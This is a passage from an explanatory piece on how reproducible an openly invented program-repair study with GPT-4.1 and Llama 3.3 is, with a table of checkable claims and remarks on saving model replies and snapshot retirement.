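| Did the script extract the right code from GPT-4.1's replies? | Yes, using the saved replies |
| Do the repairs pass the tests? | Yes, using the saved containers |
| Would other developers judge the repairs in the same way? | Yes |
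| Are the averages, intervals and statistical test correct? | Yes |
| Does Llama 3.3 get a similar score again? | Yes, with suitable hardware |
| Would GPT-4.1 get a similar score in five new runs? | No |
| Would GPT-4.1 repair more bugs with a different prompt? | No |
| Would GPT-4.1 do as well on other bugs? | No |
| Did GPT-4.1 really write the saved replies? | No, the reader has to trust the researchers and OpenAI |

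Chen, Zaharia and Zou corrected for the formatting marks around GPT-4's code, and anyone with the saved replies could still repeat that correction. But Kang and colleagues could test a revised prompt only because GPT-3.5's newer snapshot was still available.

Saving the replies is cheap. At about four characters per token, 1,200 replies of the maximum length would take up about 20 MB.

The invented study's timing is a weakness, though. If a reviewer asked in February 2027 for a test with a different prompt, the researchers could run it only on Llama 3.3. They could have reduced this risk by choosing a snapshot with a later shutdown date or testing several reasonable prompts before January.
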